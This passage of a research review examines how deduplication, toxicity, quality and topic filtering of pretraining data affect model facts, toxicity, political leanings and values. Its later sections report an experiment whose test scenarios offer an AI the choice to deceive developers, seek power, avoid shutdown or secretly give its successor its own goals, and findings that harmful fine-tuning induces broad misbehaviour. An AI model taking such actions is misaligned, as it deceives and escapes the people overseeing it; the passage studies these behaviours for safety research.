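Monofacts also have a benefit. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, fine-tuned two models of 12 and 20 billion parameters to propose chemical formulas with given properties. They used a looser definition of a monofact, counting any example whose combination of elements appeared only once in the training set. More monofacts led to more correct formulas that were not in the training data. When the team tested the larger model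 on unseen materials from the same database as its training examples, more monofacts also led to more wrong formulas. Training on the data three or five times made the models less well calibrated, and extra monofacts then no longer led to more correct new formulas.

These fine-tuning results do not show that developers should leave duplicates in pretraining data. They are better evidence for repeating a few carefully checked documents. Miao and Kearns repeated a random selection of true biographies, while the most repeated text on the web includes cookie notices, templates and spam. Fine-tuning also starts from a model that has already learned the language. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that exact repeats in pretraining can waste much of the compute, and such repeats also make recitation more likely.

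### What happens to facts when copies disappear

Deduplication removes repeated pages or passages, while the theory concerns how often each fact appears. If forty news sites print the same agency report, deduplication keeps only one copy, and any fact that appears nowhere else becomes a monofact. Ten people's own accounts of a chess tournament would all stay in the corpus because the wording differs.

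The theory does not establish that the model will hallucinate more as a result. The monofact rate estimates what is missing only if the documents are independent draws. The forty reprints were not independent reports, and a deduplicated corpus is not a random sample either. In the earlier example, removing every repeat from the 1,000 statements leaves 370, all of them monofacts. A monofact rate of 100% would imply that every further statement from the source will be new, but the true figure is still about 30%.

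There is better reason to expect the model to remember the fact less well. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about half as much after 100 exposures to each fact as after 1,000. *FictionalQA* (2025) also cites evidence that models do better on knowledge tests when their training data mentions the relevant people and things more often. That evidence is correlational, and often-mentioned subjects may be easier for other reasons. Lee and colleagues did not study such drawbacks of deduplication, but they acknowledge that answering questions without looking anything up requires memorization.

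Duplicate pages also affect which claim a model is more likely to produce when pages conflict. In the two invented cases below, deduplication reduces each set of copies to one page.

| Pages that give a date for the same event | Share with the true date before | Share with the true date after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 independent pages with the true date, 60 copies of one page with a false date | 9% | 86% |
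| 50 copies of one page with the true date, 1 page with a false date | 98% | 50% |

The best argument that deduplication makes a model more truthful is that sixty copies of a mistake are no better evidence than one. But people also tend to copy pages they trust, and deduplication discards that signal. Both effects are inferred from how training weights text. It is unclear whether mistakes or reliable pages are copied more often on the web, and a quality filter may not correct the result, since filters like GPT-3's gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores.

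There is some evidence that deduplication can make a model favour out-of-date information. *Dated Data* (2024) tested how well models predict successive monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles. The ordinary Pythia models best predicted versions from around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the builders of The Pile deliberately included three times. For the deduplicated Pythia models, which lacked the extra copies, the best match was older and less sharply defined because older versions from Common Crawl had more influence.

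The two sets of Pythia models share a design, so the difference in their results probably comes from their data. The study measured how well the models predict text rather than how they answer questions, but a model that fits older articles better may also be more likely to name a former mayor as the current one.

When deduplication misses near-copies of older pages, it can also leave a model with older knowledge. The RedPajama models' training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in the corpus were earlier versions, many of them near-copies that deduplication had missed. The 7-billion-parameter model predicted versions from mid-2019 best.

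### Lost attributions

Lee and colleagues warn that when deduplication deletes an attribution but leaves the attributed text, a model can learn the text without learning its source.

C4's deduplication kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once. If a satirical news site ended every story with the same three sentences saying that its reports and quotations are invented, this rule would leave the notice under one story and remove it from the rest, which would then look like ordinary news. The same could happen to a notice that a company paid for an article, or to a standard paragraph that credits a translator.

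Lee and colleagues did not test whether deduplication makes models less truthful by removing information about sources. Their method removes only repeated passages of at least 50 tokens, so a short phrase such as "according to the ministry" would normally survive unless it was part of a longer repeat. Labelling pages with their website's name might preserve some of this information, though the name alone is not enough to identify a story as satire.

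### Educational filtering and confidence

Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, examined how the choice of web data affects accuracy and confidence. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference text. The web pages came from FineWeb-Edu (which has a strict educational filter), DCLM's corpus, or RefinedWeb (which has no quality classifier).

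Alignment here means the correlation, across benchmarks, between the model's accuracy and the average probability it gave to its chosen answers. The table shows how the results changed when FineWeb-Edu replaced RefinedWeb. The inference tests mostly require the model to judge whether one statement follows from another.

| Model size | Inference accuracy | Inference alignment | Science accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
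| 240 million | +5.0 points | −0.80 | +2.1 points |
| 1 billion | −4.4 points | +0.16 | +2.5 points |

On the inference tests, training on the filtered pages made the small model more accurate but lowered its alignment from 0.68 to −0.12. In the larger model, accuracy fell and alignment rose. After instruction tuning, the accuracy changes were smaller but went in the same direction at each size. Filtering improved science accuracy at both sizes, with a slight loss of alignment. A developer who tested the filter only on the small model would therefore have misjudged its effect on inference in the larger one.

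Alignment in this sense measures how closely a model's average confidence tracks its score across benchmarks, so a model can be perfectly aligned and still poorly calibrated. Suppose a model scores 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on four benchmarks, with average confidence of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the model is overconfident by 30 points on every benchmark. The measure also compares averages for whole benchmarks rather than individual answers, so a negative correlation does not show that a model is more confident when it is wrong, although Fan and colleagues suggest it does.

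The experiment also used only four inference benchmarks, so one unusual result could change the correlation a great deal. FineWeb-Edu and RefinedWeb differ in more than the educational filter, so the filter may not account for all the changes. The experiment is good evidence that the effects of a corpus can depend on model size, but it does not show whether educational filtering improves calibration.

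### Results on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) reports TruthfulQA scores for models with 1.1 to 1.4 billion parameters. The paper's own models trained on RefinedWeb or SlimPajama, a deduplicated version of the RedPajama corpus with about half as many tokens. These models all had the same design and trained on the same number of tokens.

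| Model or training data | Training tokens | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT | 26 billion | 42.7 |
| OLMo | 3 trillion | 33.0 |
| RedPajama model | 330 billion | 34.3 |
| SlimPajama, all sources | 330 billion | 38.4 |
| SlimPajama, web pages only | 330 billion | 34.8 |
| SlimPajama, 91% web pages and 9% code | 330 billion | 38.6 |
| RefinedWeb | 330 billion | 37.9 |

The model trained on all of SlimPajama scored 4.1 points higher than the RedPajama model. Deduplication may not explain the difference, because SlimPajama also had some low-quality text removed and the two models differ in design. Replacing 9% of the web pages with computer code raised the score by almost as much, 3.8 points, though code seems unlikely to correct popular misconceptions.

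The highest score in the table belongs to Cerebras-GPT, which had by far the least training and the lowest average over four benchmarks. A high score at this size may reflect ignorance, since a model that has learned little from the web has also learned few of its misconceptions. *RedPajama* (2024) compares many filters and deduplication settings using models of 468 million and 1.6 billion parameters. It ran TruthfulQA but left it out of its average scores, which were meant for benchmarks that can distinguish between datasets in small models. TruthfulQA probably cannot distinguish between datasets at that scale.

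## Do filters change the values and opinions a model absorbs?

Removing abusive pages from the training data makes a model less likely to write abuse, but also somewhat worse at recognising it. Researchers know much less about how filtering affects a model's opinions. The political leanings of pretraining corpora and of models are strongly correlated, but this does not show that filtering a corpus would change a model's politics. In the clearest experiment on values, adding documents about well-behaved AI systems changed a model's choices much more than removing text about AI did.

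None of these studies isolates the effect of duplicated or templated pages. Deduplication weakens the influence of widely copied text, so it might make a model less likely to express the views in a much-reprinted press release, but this is untested.

### Three measures and their weaknesses

The oldest measure is toxic output. Researchers give a model the start of a text, let it continue, and score the result with a classifier, usually Perspective API from Google's Jigsaw unit. The score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, which includes profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. Jigsaw trained the classifier on labelled comments from online forums, so its scores reflect the labellers' norms, and it flags some harmless text. The score also depends more on wording than on values, so a model that politely recommends cheating a pensioner could get a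 low score.

Political opinions need a different test. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used 239 statements from online questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement is about free childcare for all parents. The team put each statement to a model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. The model's stance on a policy p is

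$$\text{stance}(p) = \frac{1}{|J_p|}\sum_{j \in J_p} a_{p,j}\, r_j$$

J_p is the set of statements relevant to the policy. For each statement, a is 1 if agreeing with it supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes the policy, and r is the model's response, from −1 (disagree) to 1 (agree). A stance near 1 or −1 means the model takes the same side however the statements are worded. A stance near 0 is harder to interpret, because a model with balanced views and a model that answers at random both score near 0. Models that have only been pretrained are especially hard to test this way, because they often give no valid answer.

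The third measure is a choice between two actions. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,174 scenarios written by a language model, each with one acceptable action and one "misaligned" action that would help an AI system to gain power, deceive people or avoid shutdown. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. The model being tested answers with a single letter. Its answer shows what it predicts an AI would choose, which may differ from what it would do itself with real tools over a long task. Guessing gives 50%, so a score near 50% may mean only that the model didn't understand the question.

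### What toxicity filters did in 2023

The two audits of harm filters relied on an experiment in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). The team trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two corpora, C4 and The Pile. They deduplicated both first, and used a version of C4 that had not been filtered with its list of banned words. For some models, they removed the documents that Perspective API scored as most toxic, using thresholds from lenient to strict. One inverse filter removed the least toxic documents instead.

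The table shows average percentage changes for C4, compared with a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The researchers fine-tuned each model on similar examples before the recognition and question-answering tests.

| Filter | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, removes the least toxic | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
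| Removes scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| C4's list of banned words | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |

The strictest filter roughly halved toxic output but also made the model worse at recognising toxic text. Most of that loss came from two sets of hateful messages that people had written to fool classifiers, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. On the other two tests, scores fell by less than 2 points. A model trained on strictly filtered text might therefore still recognise ordinary abuse fairly well but miss disguised abuse.

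Perspective API both filtered the training text and scored the output, which probably exaggerates the benefit. Some of the benefit is real, however, because the word list does not use that classifier and still reduced toxic output by a quarter. But the list was wasteful, removing 21% of the text, including much harmless writing about sexual minorities, while the classifier achieved almost the same reduction by removing 14%.

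Filtering also left the models with less text to learn from, which may explain some of the losses in question answering. But the amount of text alone cannot explain the results, because removing the least toxic 8% of C4 raised scores on both recognition and question answering, while removing the most toxic 5% lowered both. Some of the smaller differences could be noise.

### Quality filters and toxic output

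Filtering pretraining data for quality can make a model's output more toxic. Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 with a classifier that Google had used for its PaLM models. The classifier favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Models trained on the filtered data were up to 1.8% better at recognising toxicity, but their toxic output rose by 7% to 11%.

A filter that selects for good writing may also select for swearing and violence, since well-written text can be full of both. In The Pile, books scored highly for quality but also contained the most profanity and sexual content. Removing them from the training data reduced toxic output by 6.2%, while removing Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%.

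This explanation cannot be complete, because removing the highest-quality text from C4 also raised toxic output, by 9.7%. The measurements are also noisy. For one of the three tests behind the average, the paper gives two scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4, 3.9 and 3.4, and it compares the quality filters with the lower one. With 3.9 as the baseline, the increases would be roughly half as large. The safest conclusion is that this quality filter did not reduce toxic output.

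These models are small by current standards, and none had the post-training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Companies rarely offer the public a model without this training, so a filter may affect the finished assistant quite differently.

### Can a little toxic text help?

A model that has seen abusive text in pretraining may be easier to train not to produce it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by adding toxic text instead of removing it. The team trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 alone and on mixtures in which posts from the message board 4chan made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the text. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so the 4chan posts did not displace better text. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

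The argument depends on how a model stores concepts. A network represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its greatest overlap with any other:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each v is a direction of length 1, so the value is 0 if the concept shares nothing with the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If the direction for insults largely coincides with the direction for informal speech, suppressing insults would also make the model stiff and formal.

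A toy model had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions, so some of them inevitably overlapped. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, those patterns overlapped more than the others, and adding examples of them reduced the difference. The researchers expected toxicity to behave similarly in a language model trained on clean text.

Simple classifiers were trained to tell toxic from harmless text using only the language model's internal activity. They were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate, on average, for the model trained on data containing 25% 4chan text than for the model trained without any. The average gain was small, but more of the 4chan-trained model's components separated the two kinds of text very well, and the next experiment relied on the best components.

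That experiment used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction for toxicity as it generates text. The table gives the models' loss on ordinary web text and their toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of text about minority groups.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
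| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model when neither was corrected, but less toxic under every correction. Weak steering worked especially well, making it less toxic than the clean model was under strong steering, with much less damage to its predictions. Strong steering almost eliminated toxicity but raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, an increase in perplexity from about 14 to 25.

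The researchers also used ToxiGen to train their classifiers, so the ToxiGen scores may overstate how well the method works. On a different set of prompts, weak steering reduced toxicity to 20.1 for the model trained with 4chan posts and 24.8 for the one trained without them, a smaller but still useful difference.

Adding more toxic text helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the corpus, then rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With preference training, the toxicity score fell from 33.9 at 5% to 27.5 at 10% and 26.9 at 15%, then rose to 29.3 at 20%. Li and colleagues do not recommend 10% in general, because the best share may depend on the size of the model and the corpus.

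The experiment is a good argument against trying to remove every trace of abuse. It is weaker evidence against ordinary filtering, because training data that is 10% 4chan contains far more abuse than a typical crawl. In unfiltered C4, only about 5% of the text scored above 0.9 for toxicity. The benefit also depends on correcting the model after pretraining, and a model released without that correction would be more toxic.

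### Political leanings in the data and in the model

Ceron and colleagues examined opinions rather than abuse. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each of six datasets and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The figures below come from the 2026 revision of the paper.

| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
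|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 instructions | post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preferences | post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than 90% of the documents in every dataset were neutral, and most of those had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones in the pretraining corpora. The post-training data contained less political text but leaned further left. Safety training may explain some of that lean, because the political documents in the post-training data were often about stereotypes, respect and harmful requests, and a refusal to write a racist joke could easily count as left-leaning.

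These ratios are uncertain because the labelling models make errors. In a test on American news articles, the models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and labelled most of the rest as neutral. If they made the same errors on Dolma 3, the true ratio would be about 2.3 instead of 1.8.

But a web corpus contains far more neutral text than that test did, so false alarms matter more. The labelling models gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. Their error rate on recipes and product pages must be much lower, since they labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political. Even so, if they wrongly gave a political label to 2% of all its documents, a third of the documents labelled political would be neutral. The ratio could then be too high or too low, depending on which label the neutral documents received.

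Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance without the labelling models by counting documents from 94 popular American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of those documents in the three corpora that record web addresses. This check is not fully independent, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) counted as left-leaning to begin with.

### Why the correlation does not prove a cause

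The team next compared the opinions in each dataset with those of the model trained on it, on eight issues including welfare, migration, the environment, and law and order. They scored each issue by subtracting the number of documents opposed from the number in favour and dividing by the total of the two. In RefinedWeb, for instance, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.36.

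Across the eight issues, dataset scores and model scores had an average correlation of 0.88 over seven model-dataset pairs. The correlation was highest for the instruction-tuned Olmo 3 (0.96) and lowest for Pythia (0.66, not statistically significant). With only eight issues, even the stronger correlations are imprecise. For the Falcon model trained on RefinedWeb, the plausible range was 0.46 to 0.98.

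A larger problem is that the corpora are so alike. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, although the researchers chose models that shared little training data. A model that resembles its own corpus will therefore resemble the others almost as closely. To show that models take their opinions from their data, researchers would need corpora with clearly different opinions, and models that differ in the same way. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative, not causal.

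The similarity between the corpora suggests that common filters leave the broad direction of political opinion intact. The strength of opinion varied somewhat. For example, The Pile and RefinedWeb differed from the two Olmo corpora in how strongly they opposed free-market policies. Dolma 3, which was filtered with a quality classifier, also had a lower ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents than RefinedWeb, which was not. This does not support the suspicion that quality classifiers push a corpus to the left. But the corpora also differ in their sources and dates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter.

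### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues isolated the effect of text about AI to test whether a model trained on many stories and articles about dangerous AI learns to act like the AI they describe. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM's corpus. The training was nearly identical apart from the text about AI.

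For one model, the team removed that text with a list of words and phrases. The list excluded any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000" (the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*), or a word like "robot" together with a word like "kills". The team deliberately made the list too broad. For example, it included "transformer", which can mean a type of neural network or a piece of electrical equipment. The list flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, which the team replaced with second copies of other documents.

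The team trained two more models on the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents, written as news reports, research papers, textbook chapters and film summaries. In each document, an AI faces a situation like those in the test. The AI takes the misaligned action in one set of documents and the acceptable action in the other. The team wrote documents for 2,671 of the questions, about 2,800 of each kind per question, and held back the other 1,503 questions to see whether the effect would spread to them.

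The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before and after post-training. It includes a fifth and sixth model that received the synthetic documents only in the last 9% of pretraining. In the tests after post-training, the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Before, matched questions | Before, held-back questions | After, matched questions | After, held-back questions |
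|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misbehaving AI added late | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Well-behaved AI added late | 6% | 4% | 14% | 13% |

Before post-training, removing text about AI lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Adding documents about misbehaving AI throughout training raised it only to 51%, with no change on the held-back questions. Since guessing gives 50%, this is weak evidence that the model had learned to misbehave. The rise to 67% when the documents were added late in training is much stronger evidence.

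The filtered model's result needs some caution for the same reason. The unfiltered model favoured one answer position, such as A, more strongly than the other models did. The team asked every question in both orders, so a model that always chose A would score exactly 50%. Part of the gap between 45% and 31% may therefore reflect how well the models handled multiple-choice questions. The team also trained each model only once, at a cost of roughly $35,000.

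### Removing text compared with adding it

Adding good examples clearly worked better than filtering in this experiment. Doing both lowered the misaligned rate before post-training only from 9%, with the added examples alone, to 4%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained without any text about AI has never seen the dilemmas in the test, whereas the added documents show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. The toxicity results fit this explanation, since a model that had seen abuse was easier to steer away from it.

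The comparison favours addition, however, because the synthetic documents closely matched the test, while the filter removed good, bad and neutral text about AI alike. The model also improved on held-back questions, so it had not just learned particular answers, but those questions came from a textbook on the same risks. Public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI, which matched the test less closely, helped far less than the targeted documents.

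The added documents had little effect on general personality scores either, so they seem to have taught a specific pattern of choices rather than a better character. They may also have made the model less capable. After post-training, the model given good examples throughout averaged 45% on seven general tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model, and scored 74% rather than 85% on easy school science. Adding the examples late reduced the average only to 47%.

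Filtering has worked better against specific knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained without text related to biological threats still lacked that knowledge after people tried to train it back in. Filtering out toxic or harmful text did not give lasting protection, and sometimes made models easier to attack after safety training. A plausible reason is that a model can easily put together an insult from ordinary words but cannot work out a laboratory method it has never read about.

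*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes using filters to change a model's character, for instance by removing stories about AI systems that turn on people. The paper predicts that its results on dangerous capabilities will carry over to character, but does not test this. The difference between knowledge and conduct in *Deep Ignorance* is a reason to doubt that prediction.

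### Does post-training decide?

Many developers treat pretraining as the source of a model's abilities and post-training as the source of its values. Tice and colleagues' results partly support this view. Post-training reduced the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one from 14 points to 6, and removed most of the differences in personality scores. It also reversed one ranking. The model that had read about misbehaving AI throughout training ended at 21%, below the unfiltered model's 34%. The team suggests that post-training can correct a behaviour more easily when the model already represents it clearly.

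But some differences remained after post-training. The model with good examples throughout finished 25 points below the unfiltered one, and the model that read about misbehaving AI late in pretraining finished 8 points above it. Whether a model reads a kind of text last before post-training may matter more than how much of the whole corpus that text makes up. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) similarly reports that the final stretch of pretraining text influenced how quickly a trained habit of refusing requests wore off during later, harmless training.

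The post-training in the experiment was also fairly weak. Its safety examples dealt mainly with toxic language and dangerous requests, not with AI systems that deceive or seek power, and it omitted the reinforcement learning that leading companies use. On the same test with the same prompt, two of the Allen Institute's own 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time, although neither had trained on the synthetic documents. They differ from the experimental models in many ways, but their scores show that a developer can reach a low rate without such documents.

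Results are mixed on whether the effects of pretraining data last through further training. When Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models' rates of misalignment hardly changed. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models resisted attacks better after further training in mathematics if safety-related text entered pretraining at the start or a fifth of the way through. But *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that fine-tuning image generators on entirely safe pictures eroded the benefit of removing unsafe ones from the pretraining data.

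Harmful fine-tuning overcame the effect of good examples in the earlier training data. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, including the one that had earlier been trained on millions of documents about well-behaved AI.
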